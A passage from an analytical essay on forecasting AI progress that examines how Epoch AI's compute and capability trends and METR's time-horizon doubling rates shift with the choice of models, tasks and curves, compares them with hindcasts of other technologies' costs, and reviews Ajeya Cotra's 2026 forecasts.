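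However, nobody wrote the rule down before seeing the data. Sevilla and colleagues chose their thresholds by inspection, and their standard procedure removes low outliers but not high ones, so they had to make an exception to remove the AlphaGo programs. Epoch AI's stated reasons also apply to systems it did not remove. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, learned through large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated games and were among the largest training runs of 2019. A rule based on the kind of system would have removed all four programs, but Epoch AI named only the two AlphaGo programs as exclusions, and those were the two that distorted the fit.

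Whether the exclusion is right depends on what is being forecast. An analyst predicting the compute of the next large language model has good reason to leave out game-playing systems, preferably all of them. But if the forecast is of the most compute any developer will use in a single run, the AlphaGo programs belong in the data with all their compute counted, since they show that a company can suddenly use far more than the trend suggests.

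A later analysis by Epoch AI starts in 2018, so it doesn't require judging whether individual systems are outliers. It covers 63 models that were in the top 10 by training compute at release, excluding fine-tuned versions of earlier models. Compute grew 4.2 times a year, with an 80% interval of 3.7 to 4.6, and the rate was similar for the top 5 or top 15 and for start dates from 2017 to 2019. This agrees with the 2024 estimate without the AlphaGo programs, but the support is not fully independent because Epoch AI chose the period after its earlier work had found a slowdown around 2018.

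## AI time horizons refitted with models and tasks removed

A training-compute trend depends on which models are included. METR's time-horizon trend also depends on the choice of tasks, because each model's horizon is estimated by a fit to its results on those tasks. Adding, removing or correcting a task can change the horizons of many models at once, including models released years earlier.

### How tasks become points and points become a line

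METR first fits a logistic curve to each model's results and reads off the horizon where the curve crosses 50%. For the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on each task and counted every attempt as a pass or a fail. On tasks with partial scores, an attempt passed if it reached a threshold based on human performance. The tasks come in families of up to 20 similar tasks. Each task in a family of n gets a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 20 counts as about four and a half tasks.

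METR then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release date. It measured 16 models for the 2025 paper but fitted the main trend only to the 12 at the frontier: GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5, two versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o, three Claude Sonnet models, o1-preview, o1 and o3. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR tested the closest available models and used the originals' release dates.

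The trend line reaches back to 2019 only because Kwa and colleagues added shorter tasks. None of their original tasks took much less than a minute, and GPT-3 failed them all. The models they could measure, released from 2023 onwards, gave a doubling time of about six months, while those from 2024 alone gave about three. They decided that a forecast based on such unstable rates would not be reliable, so they wrote 66 tasks that take people between 1 and 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. With these they could measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

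### Leaving out one model at a time

The table below shows how much each model affects the slope of a line refitted to METR's rounded horizons for the 12 models. With all 12 included, the doubling time is 204 days, close to the published 207. The last column uses only the seven models from 2024 and 2025.

| Model left out | Doubling time, 12 models since 2019 | Doubling time, 7 models since 2024 |
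|---|---|---|
| None | 204 days | 109 days |
| GPT-2 | 195 days | not in this fit |
| GPT-3 | 201 days | not in this fit |
| GPT-3.5 | 208 days | not in this fit |
| GPT-4o | 202 days | 118 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 204 days | 100 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 205 days | 103 days |
| o3 | 209 days | 120 days |

Dropping any single model changes the doubling time of the long trend by no more than about 5%. Dropping GPT-2 has the largest effect. It lies fairly close to the line, but it was released 4.4 years before the average release date, which gives it a leverage of 0.53, compared with 0.15 for o3. The time horizon of o3 is twice as long as the line predicts, but dropping o3 adds only five days to the doubling time. In the shorter series, where the doubling time is about half as long, dropping o3 adds 11 days.

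About nine months after the paper came out, one of its main authors replied to critics in a note for METR, arguing that it doesn't matter whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds because the slope is "pretty similar" either way. In the refit above, 0.5 seconds gives a doubling time of 183 days and 3 seconds gives 211. Both are around half a year, so the argument holds for the general rate of progress. But the difference adds up to six months over the 6.5 doublings between o3 and a one-month horizon.

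### What moved the forecast in the 2025 paper

Kwa and colleagues tested how much several sources of error could change the date when the trend reaches a one-month horizon. For each source, they randomly altered the data 10,000 times, refitting the trend and recording the new date each time.

Three of the tests resampled the data, drawing a new set of tasks, attempts or models from the existing ones. Another test varied the settings of the logistic fit, including the weights for task families. A fifth multiplied the length of every task by a random factor, with a spread based on how much human completion times differ. According to the author's note for METR, this last source of error had very little effect.

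The paper's discussion gives the resulting 80% interval as mid-2028 to mid-2030, although the introduction puts its end in mid-2031. Starting the fit in 2024 brought the central date forward by about two years, roughly the width of the discussion's interval. The researchers had little confidence in the faster, seven-model trend.

Requiring a higher success rate barely changed the slope. The time horizon at 80% success is four to six times shorter than at 50%, but it doubled every 204 days, compared with every 207 days at 50%.

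Changing the set of tasks made a much larger difference. On METR's own tasks, the time horizon of 2024 models doubled every 143 days. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard test made from real software problems, it doubled about every 70 days. Kwa and colleagues traced much of this gap to errors in the lengths of easy tasks. The test's annotators had estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who already knew the code. The researchers used a length of 3.9 minutes for fixes labelled as under 15 minutes, but their own contractors took an average of 33 minutes on the four they tried.

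Underestimating how long easy tasks take lowers the horizons of weak models most. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks and 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, while o1's horizons were 39 and 51 minutes, respectively. The trend line for SWE-bench Verified starts too low, so it rises too fast.

Kwa and colleagues also split their tasks into a messier half and a less messy half. A task's "messiness" score is the number of features it has from a list of 16 that make real work harder, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier half, but on tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. This is some evidence that the trend isn't confined to the tidiest tasks. However, the messiest task scored only 8 out of 16, and the researchers estimate that writing a good research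 paper would score between 9 and 15.

### New tasks and a new slope in January 2026

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and corrected the description or estimated length of 53 others. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The last column of the table shows when a model would reach a one-month horizon, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's new horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025.

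| Models in the fit | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | One-month horizon at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | February 2027 |

The recent trend became steeper because the estimated horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. A line through just the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 has a doubling time of 172 days with the old estimates and 151 days with the new ones. Both lines use the same models and release dates, so the change comes entirely from the new estimates.

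The trend since 2019 did not change, partly because METR kept the old horizons for the three oldest models instead of retesting them, which would have required major changes to the testing software. Those three models have most of the leverage in the long series, so their unchanged horizons limit how far the fitted line can move. The agreement between the two long-run figures is therefore weak evidence that the new tasks give the same result as the old ones.

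METR retested only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, so the two sets of models are not identical either.

The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. But that interval describes how much the result might vary with a completely new set of tasks, and METR had kept 155 of the old ones, so a change this large is more surprising than the interval suggests. METR attributes the change to the added tasks, which it says probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. It had no strict rule for which tasks to include, but added ones that had not been ready for the 2025 paper and had since passed its quality checks.

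### Corrections to the newest horizons

Two months later, METR published a further note explaining a mistake in the logistic fit. The software had been penalising steep curves (a technique called regularisation), which made every curve too shallow. A strong model passes most tasks, so a curve that falls too gently reaches 50% at too long a task length, which overstates the model's horizon. For weak models, the same error made the horizon too short. Correcting it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

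Occasional failures on easy tasks can also make a curve too shallow. The logistic formula predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a task of a few minutes, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve. To test this, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. Although this improved the model's measured performance, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

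A shallow curve puts the 50% and 80% horizons far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that Opus 4.5 had set a record 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, while its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as that of older models. When a two-parameter curve is fitted, the same results can suggest rapid progress at one success rate and none at another.

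METR also tried other curves for Claude Opus 4.6, and the estimated time horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5. It then removed one family of tasks at a time and tested how well each type of curve predicted results on the removed tasks. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model predicted them best. Estimating a separate steepness for each model apparently added more noise than information.

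Removing public tasks caused the largest single change. Anyone can read the instructions and solutions for 34 of the 228 tasks, so a developer could have trained on them, even by accident. Leaving these tasks out changed the 50% horizon by no more than 10% for most models, but cut it by 40% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of this drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning problems that METR rates at eight hours each. Opus 4.6 solved several of them every time, including one that Opus 4.5 had never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised these. METR concluded that the model is probably just good at this kind of problem. A model's horizon can therefore depend heavily on how many problems of one kind the test contains.

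Errors in task length probably make the newest horizons too long as well. METR found that about 80% of its estimated lengths are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that appear longest probably include many whose length METR overestimated. Capping every task at eight hours cuts recent horizons by 10 to 15%. A simulation of the noise suggests that the best models' horizons could be about 30% too long, but METR could not rule out an overestimate anywhere from zero to 60%.

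Most of these changes lower the latest points, so they would also slow the trend slightly. A fit to the main record-setting models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 gives a doubling time of 131 days. Cutting only Opus 4.6's horizon by 40% lengthens this to about 135 days, and cutting the horizons of all the record-setters from GPT-5 onwards by 30% lengthens it to about 143 days. METR's replacement of tasks in January changed the doubling time by more than either of these cuts.

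### The November 2026 estimate

By May 2026, METR was warning on its results page that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The update by Kinniment and colleagues in November therefore used new, harder tasks. It covers public models, the best of which reached a horizon of 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the new tasks are estimated to take far longer than those in the original set, and some are more open-ended.

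The new doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is shorter than January's estimate for models since 2023 (131 days) but longer than its estimate for models since 2024 (89 days). The tasks have changed again, so these differences don't show whether progress sped up or slowed down during 2026.

After the January release, a LessWrong post, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so quickly. METR's figure of a doubling every 3.6 months is also about tenfold growth a year, so it shows no such slowdown by November.

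The doubling time describes mostly software tasks, and models did worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Are there enough long tasks?

The Decoder objected that METR's test "only covers 14 samples". The full set had 170 tasks at the time, but only 14 of them took eight hours or more. When a model passes nearly all the short tasks, its estimated horizon depends mainly on the few long ones.

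Adding long tasks helped only partly, because METR has measured human times for just five of the 31 in Time Horizon 1.1 and estimated the rest. But according to the author's note for METR, the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grows with task length wouldn't change the doubling time much.

This is a good defence of the long trend but a weaker one of the recent acceleration. Suppose METR estimated long tasks to be twice their true length, and this doubled the measured horizons of the newest models. From GPT-2 to o3, horizons doubled 11.7 times, so removing one doubling would lengthen the doubling time from 207 days to about 226. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, horizons doubled only 6.5 times, so removing one would lengthen the doubling time from 151 days to 179. The note includes this objection, credited to a colleague, Tom Cunningham, who pointed out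 that such an error could make METR misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

ErnestScribbler, whose reanalysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%, found a related problem that could not be confirmed or ruled out with the available data. METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, who would finish them faster. The measured lengths of hard tasks would then be too short relative to those of easy tasks, and the true trend would be steeper than the published one. Overestimated task lengths would have the opposite effect.

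### Does testing only leading models bias the trend?

Because METR can't test every model, it prioritizes evaluations that people use to assess AI risks. In mid-2026, its results page still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. If any of these would have set a record, the frontier line is missing a data point.

One missing record matters little to the long trend, as the refits above show, but it could change a short recent trend by about 10%. METR did not retest weaker models because they were unlikely to affect the trend, which is fitted only to models that led at release. The doubling time therefore describes the best available model rather than the typical one. Companies whose models never led could be improving faster or slower without affecting the line.

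The choice of tasks may matter more than the choice of models. According to the author's note for METR, test developers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years. Such a test is most sensitive to the kinds of progress its developers expected. Companies also train their models on problems that a computer can grade, and nearly all of METR's original tasks are of this type.

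### Does the logistic curve create the straight line?

The logistic fit could make steady exponential growth look more natural than it is. Rearranging its formula gives

log h = log t + (1/β) × log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the model's chance of completing a task of length t. If the last term rises by the same amount every year, the horizon h grows exponentially. A steady improvement in the odds of passing a test thus becomes a straight line on METR's chart, because the method measures task length on a logarithmic scale.

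However, the method doesn't force the points onto a line, because METR fits each model separately and uses no release dates until the second stage. If the odds had improved more slowly each year, the points would have curved downwards, but they have risen faster since 2024. The results were also largely the same when Kwa and colleagues tried different mixes of task lengths, other ways of estimating difficulty and partial credit for incomplete solutions.

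The weaker assumption is that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, which contradicts this. If difficulty also rises unevenly among tasks longer than a day, the time-horizon trend could bend even while ability improves steadily.

### Horizons on real research work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as calling METR's test the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. That use depends on the trend also holding for real work, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it does not. Using data from inside AI companies, Naam finds that models reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while extrapolations of METR's chart give horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also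 argues that the gap is growing.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Putting the middle of each time range into METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon doubled every five months, slower than METR's 3.6 months.

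The same calculation gives an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, which is hardly any growth. The two results differ because success rose proportionally more on the longer tasks, which makes the fitted curve shallower. The 80% figures are less reliable because they come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the two ranges. Naam's claim of a widening gap is about 80% success, and the gap at 50% is widening much more slowly.

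METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours from OpenAI's data. A gap that large is unsurprising if OpenAI's estimates assume researchers who know the code. Kwa and colleagues found that, on a few real software problems, contractors new to the code took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. A constant difference of this kind would shift the forecast dates for real work without changing the doubling time. OpenAI's researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would make the success rates understate the pace of improvement.

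## Testing fitted curves on data they have not seen

A held-out test, in which the analyst fits a curve to earlier data and measures how far it misses later results, is needed to show whether the curve predicts anything. A close fit to the earlier data is weak evidence by itself, because the curve's parameters were chosen to match those data. Refitting the curve without certain models or tasks shows how much the slope depends on them, but doesn't test its predictions.

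To test a forecast, an analyst has to hold out data from later dates. Nguyen and Fithian compared ways of estimating time horizons by scoring each one on results left out of the fit. Those scores show how well each method predicts success on unfamiliar tasks, but not how well it would forecast the performance of next year's models, because none of the methods uses release dates.

### Four curves through the same results

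*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses the task results that METR released in January 2026. It estimates every model's ability and every task's difficulty together, and models ability over time with one of four curves. A straight line gives ordinary exponential growth in the time horizon, and a quadratic gives faster-than-exponential growth. A power law can curve upward or downward, and a saturating curve levels off.

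All four fitted about equally well. The table gives the average projected date for reaching each of two time horizons at 50% success, with 95% intervals in brackets. The 125-year horizon is one possible threshold for automating the coding work at an AI company.

| Path of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
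| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The dates predicted by the straight line and the quadratic differ by ten months for reaching one month and by 31 months for reaching 125 years. Each interval is calculated as if its own curve were correct, so none of them accounts for the difference between curves.

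The analysis used a held-out score that leaves out one result at a time and predicts it from the others. The others include results from models released after the model being predicted, so the score tests how well a curve interpolates between past results. Four curves that pass through the same region will interpolate about equally well.

The analysis also fitted a curve that becomes infinite on some date. This kind of fit starts with a range of plausible dates and uses the data to narrow it. Here the data hardly narrowed the range, so any date from the fit would have been the analyst's own assumption.

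A METR researcher replied that the analysis had left out the pre-2024 models, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly upward-bending power law would fit the whole period best. A refit with all the models brought the four scores even closer together and showed a kink that none of the smooth curves fit well.

### An S-curve that later models overtook

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a coming plateau just as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On this curve, growth was fastest on 6 June 2025 and then began to slow. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

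Most of that advantage comes from the scale used to measure errors. METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes, which gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. On their scale, a 10% error in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162-minute horizon counts nine times as much as predicting zero for GPT-4's five-minute horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

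Later models have provided the missing test. An S-curve of this type is at half its ceiling when growth is fastest, so the record horizons of 91 minutes in April 2025 and 110 minutes in July imply a ceiling of a little over three hours. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after the last model in the data, and METR put its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. The interval for that estimate included the ceiling, but the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, started at 5.3 hours.

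Ge and colleagues also fitted a more elaborate curve, which multiplies an S-curve for basic ability by another for reasoning. It stays close to METR's seven-month doubling trend until about July 2026 and then levels off. By July that trend had reached a horizon of only about four hours, so the measured horizons had risen above both curves well before the two curves separated.

Their general argument still holds even though these curves failed. They proved that a product of several S-curves with staggered midpoints grows roughly exponentially until the last midpoint and then flattens. A long exponential trend may therefore be a series of separate breakthroughs, and the chart alone can't show whether another one is coming.

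### Epoch AI's break in April 2024

In December 2025, Epoch AI asked whether progress on the ECI had sped up. It took the scores of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept only those that set a record, which left 17 points. It then compared one straight line with two lines that meet at a breakpoint:

y = a + b₁ × min(t − T, 0) + b₂ × max(t − T, 0)

Here T is the breakpoint, a is the height of the line at T, and b₁ and b₂ are the slopes before and after it. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates for T, leaving out the first and last tenth of the date range, and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest sum of squared residuals (RSS). The slope was 8.3 points per year before the break and 15.5 after it, a slope ratio of 1.85.

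Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI used two scores that penalise extra parameters:

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

In both formulas, n is the number of points, k is the number of parameters, and a lower score is better. The two-line fit has four parameters, including the date of the break. Its AIC was 5.2 lower than the single line's and its BIC was 3.4 lower, which Epoch AI converts to odds of 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1 in favor of two lines. When Epoch AI resampled the frontier points 2,000 times, the two-line fit had the lower AIC in 90% of the samples and the lower BIC in about 80%.

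These odds somewhat overstate the support for the two-line fit. Searching 5,000 dates gives that fit many chances to match noise, yet the penalty counts the date as one ordinary parameter. Penalizing the fit for one more parameter would cut its BIC advantage from 3.4 to about 0.6.

Epoch AI notes that it didn't compare the break with a smooth acceleration. Its published scores allow that comparison, with a quadratic as the smooth curve. The quadratic row and the last column below come from a refit to the same 17 points.

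| Curve | Parameters | AIC | BIC | Projected record at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 | 185 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 46.1 | 48.6 | 218 |
| Two lines meeting in April 2024 | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 | 203 |

Both accelerating curves score better than the single line, but there is little difference between their scores. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence that the slope changed suddenly. Long forecasts still depend on which curve is used, since the two are 15 points apart by the end of 2028, about a year of progress at the faster slope.

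The size of the speed-up is also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the slope ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1. Much of the uncertainty comes from having only six records before the break. The first three, Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG, were released within two months in the winter of 2021–22. Removing them while keeping the break in April 2024 lowers the earlier slope to 4.5 points a year and raises the ratio to 3.6. Epoch AI reports that leaving out everything before 2023 doesn't substantially change its conclusions, which holds for the existence of a speed-up but much less for its size.

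Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, but its interval for the breakpoint ends on 19 August 2024, before OpenAI released the first of these models in September. This may be because the fitted lines before and after the breakpoint are required to meet. If reasoning models caused a sudden jump in scores, the fitted trend would have to steepen before their release to match the higher scores.

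A comparison based on AIC can also change with the choice of points. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 and compared an exponential with a hyperbola. On METR's 50% horizon the two curves nearly tied, with 55% of the AIC weight on the exponential. On another horizon, which the post defined as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers, the hyperbola got 99% of the weight. The author warns that these weights are quite sensitive to which models are included, and suggests that testing the curves on held-out data could be a better way to choose between them.

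### Eight curves scored on later models

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested fitted curves on data they had not seen, using four measures of AI ability: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It prepared the data for each measure in four ways, ranging from record-setting models alone to daily interpolated scores.

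It then fitted eight curves to each version of the data:

- a single straight line;
- separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, which need not meet;
- a line with at most one break, kept only if it improved the BIC;
- a line with a slowly growing logarithmic term;
- a quadratic;
- a power law;
- an exponential, which for the already logarithmic time horizon means double-exponential growth;
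- a hyperbola.

The test imitates a forecaster who updates the curve after every release. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to a starting date, predicted the later scores, added the next observation to the fit and repeated. The starting dates ranged from January 2024 for the time horizon to January 2025 for WeirdML. The main measure was the typical error (root mean square) on predictions up to six months past the end of the fitted data. Epoch AI chose this six-month limit in advance, as a compromise between forecasting meaningfully far ahead and working with data that covered a short period.

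Epoch AI also checked whether the ranking depended on a few points by dropping each observation in turn and comparing the curves again. For daily series, where dropping one day would change almost nothing, it dropped blocks covering 10% of the data. The set of best performers included any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI describes this as a rough guide to which curves are close, not a formal significance test.

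Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best across those three, with a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the test did not establish a precise growth rate.

On WeirdML, the single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which makes a change of slope hard to detect. The other three measures cover mostly programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and companies can easily train models. The speed-up may be smaller in other fields.

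This test is better evidence of acceleration than the December study because the curves had to predict scores outside the fit. But it was not a forecast, because Epoch AI chose its eight candidate curves in 2026, when reasoning models were already known to have done well. Nobody could have fitted a separate line to reasoning models before September 2024, so the result shows that such a line helped once the change had begun.

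### Why more releases can look like faster progress

Suppose the best achievable score rises by 10 points a year and companies release a new model once a year. The best available model is then six months old on average, so the best available score averages 5 points below the best achievable score. If companies switch to monthly releases, the average age falls to two weeks and the gap shrinks to 0.4 points. The best available score therefore gains an extra 4.6 points during the switch. A line fitted to scores from before and after the switch is too steep, although the best achievable score still rises by 10 points a year.

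Interpolation removes this effect by drawing a straight line between consecutive records and taking a value from it for every day. In this example, the interpolated values lie on the steady line at either release rate. They also give each month equal weight, however many records it contains.

Epoch AI also used interpolated values to score some predictions made from the per-release data, so that a month with many releases would not dominate the error. Its main conclusions were the same for all four ways of preparing the data, which suggests that the acceleration is not just a result of more frequent releases.

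Interpolation adds no information. A year of daily values between two models is calculated from only two test scores, and if the second is too high by chance, every value between them is too high as well. Each interpolated value also depends on the score of a model that had not yet come out on that day, so a forecaster at the time could not have known it.

### Hindcasts of older technologies

AI data series cover only a few years, so they allow few tests, and those tests overlap. Researchers have tested the same methods more thoroughly on the costs of other technologies. They use hindcasting, in which they fit a curve to the data available by some past year and compare its predictions with what happened afterward.

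In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six cost formulas on data that had not been used to fit them. They used 10 to 39 years of annual data for each of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. A generalised Moore's law has cost falling exponentially with time, while Wright's law relates cost to the total number of units ever produced. The other four formulas use annual production, a one-year delay or a combination of these.

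Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production usually grew exponentially, and when it does, both laws predict an exponential fall in cost. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws' forecast errors usually had the same sign and a similar size, so using one law to check the other is not much of a check.

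A formula by Nordhaus that combines time and production gave the worst forecasts. It fitted the past well but made large, inconsistent errors on later data, and Nagy and colleagues dropped it from their main comparison. For the remaining five formulas, forecast errors differed about ten times more between technologies than between formulas.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how forecast errors should grow with distance. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by an average amount μ plus a random shock with standard deviation K, and the shocks never wear off. The forecast for τ years ahead starts from the latest observation, not from a fitted line:

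ŷ = y₀ + μ̂τ

The estimated drift μ̂ is the average of the last m yearly changes. The intermediate observations cancel out when these changes are added, so μ̂ depends only on the first and last observations in the window, and an error in either directly affects the estimated slope.

The forecast can miss for two reasons. The τ future shocks add up to a variance of K²τ. The estimated drift has a variance of K²/m, which becomes K²τ²/m after τ years. Together they give

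variance of the miss = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

With m = 5, the expected squared forecast error is 1.2K² one year ahead and 30K² ten years ahead, so the typical error is five times as large at ten years. Uncertainty about K widens the range further when m is small. The regression formula for a prediction interval includes the error in the slope but assumes that each point scatters independently around a fixed line. In a random walk, by contrast, a result above trend raises the forecast for every later year.

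Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, using 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good years tended to follow good years. Once the formula was adjusted for this correlation, its predictions closely matched the errors. Progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted on forecasts more than about 11 years ahead.

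### Did computing behave like other technologies?

Computing costs fell much faster than most others but followed the same kind of curve, and Nagy and colleagues conclude that information technologies are not special in this respect. Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies improve more erratically, with the volatility K rising roughly in proportion to the rate of improvement.

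The table applies the simple formula to Farmer and Lafond's estimates of drift and noise, with m = 5. The typical error is one standard deviation of the error in a ten-year forecast, before allowing for correlation between years.

| Technology | Cost halves every | Typical error in cost | Same error in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 1.4 years | factor of 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Hard disks | 1.2 years | factor of 5.8 | 3.0 |
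| DRAM memory chips | 1.5 years | factor of 8.0 | 4.6 |
| PVC plastic | 9.9 years | factor of 1.4 | 4.7 |
| Solar panels | 6.9 years | factor of 2.3 | 8.2 |

Forecasts of transistor cost are less accurate than forecasts of solar-panel cost, but forecasts of when transistors will reach a given cost are more accurate. Transistor costs fall so fast that even a large error in the predicted cost shifts the date by only a few years.

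The choice of technologies probably makes these results look better than they should. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement over the full period was not statistically significant, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the start of each series could not have known which technologies to drop. The study therefore shows how well trends continue among technologies that improved, which is a narrower question than whether any given trend will continue.

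Farmer and Lafond also found that longer histories gave better forecasts, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest history they could test widely. For three of Epoch AI's four AI measures, however, a single line through the whole period predicted worse than curves that allowed for a speed-up. Old data improve a forecast unless the rate of change has shifted, in which case they bias it.

### A forecast from January 2026

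The most demanding test is a forecast published before the results exist. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence on 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% time horizon that anyone would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

Cotra started from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and extended the 2019 to 2025 trend of a little under two doublings a year, which gave somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised the estimate to 24 hours because growth might have sped up recently. The three doubling times that METR had published by the end of January show that the choice of trend made a large difference.

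| Doubling time | Period of the trend | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019 to 2025 | 18 hours |
| 131 days | since 2023 | 40 hours |
| 89 days | since 2024 | 110 hours |

In the same post, Cotra based her ECI forecast on a recent trend, Epoch AI's slope of 15.5 points a year after the April 2024 break, and predicted a rise from 154 to 169. At roughly five ECI points per doubling, that rise equals three doublings of the time horizon, which would bring it to about 39 hours. Her two forecasts therefore assumed different rates of progress, mainly because one used two years of data and the other used seven.

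METR soon estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, published on 5 March, Cotra called her January forecast much too conservative. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the interval around it was so wide. But of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once, and AI agents had built a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

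METR reported 27 hours in November, close to her January median and about a quarter of her March guess. This doesn't settle which forecast was better, because METR had changed its tasks by then and December's results could still raise the record. But the January forecast looks much less wrong than it did in March. When she multiplied her forecast by four after one release, she gave a lot of weight to a point at the end of the series, where METR's measurements were least precise.

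In December 2024, Cotra predicted 2025 scores on several benchmarks, and nearly all her predictions were too high. The main exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A week after she made her prediction, the best score on it rose from about 2% to 24%.

### Growth faster than exponential

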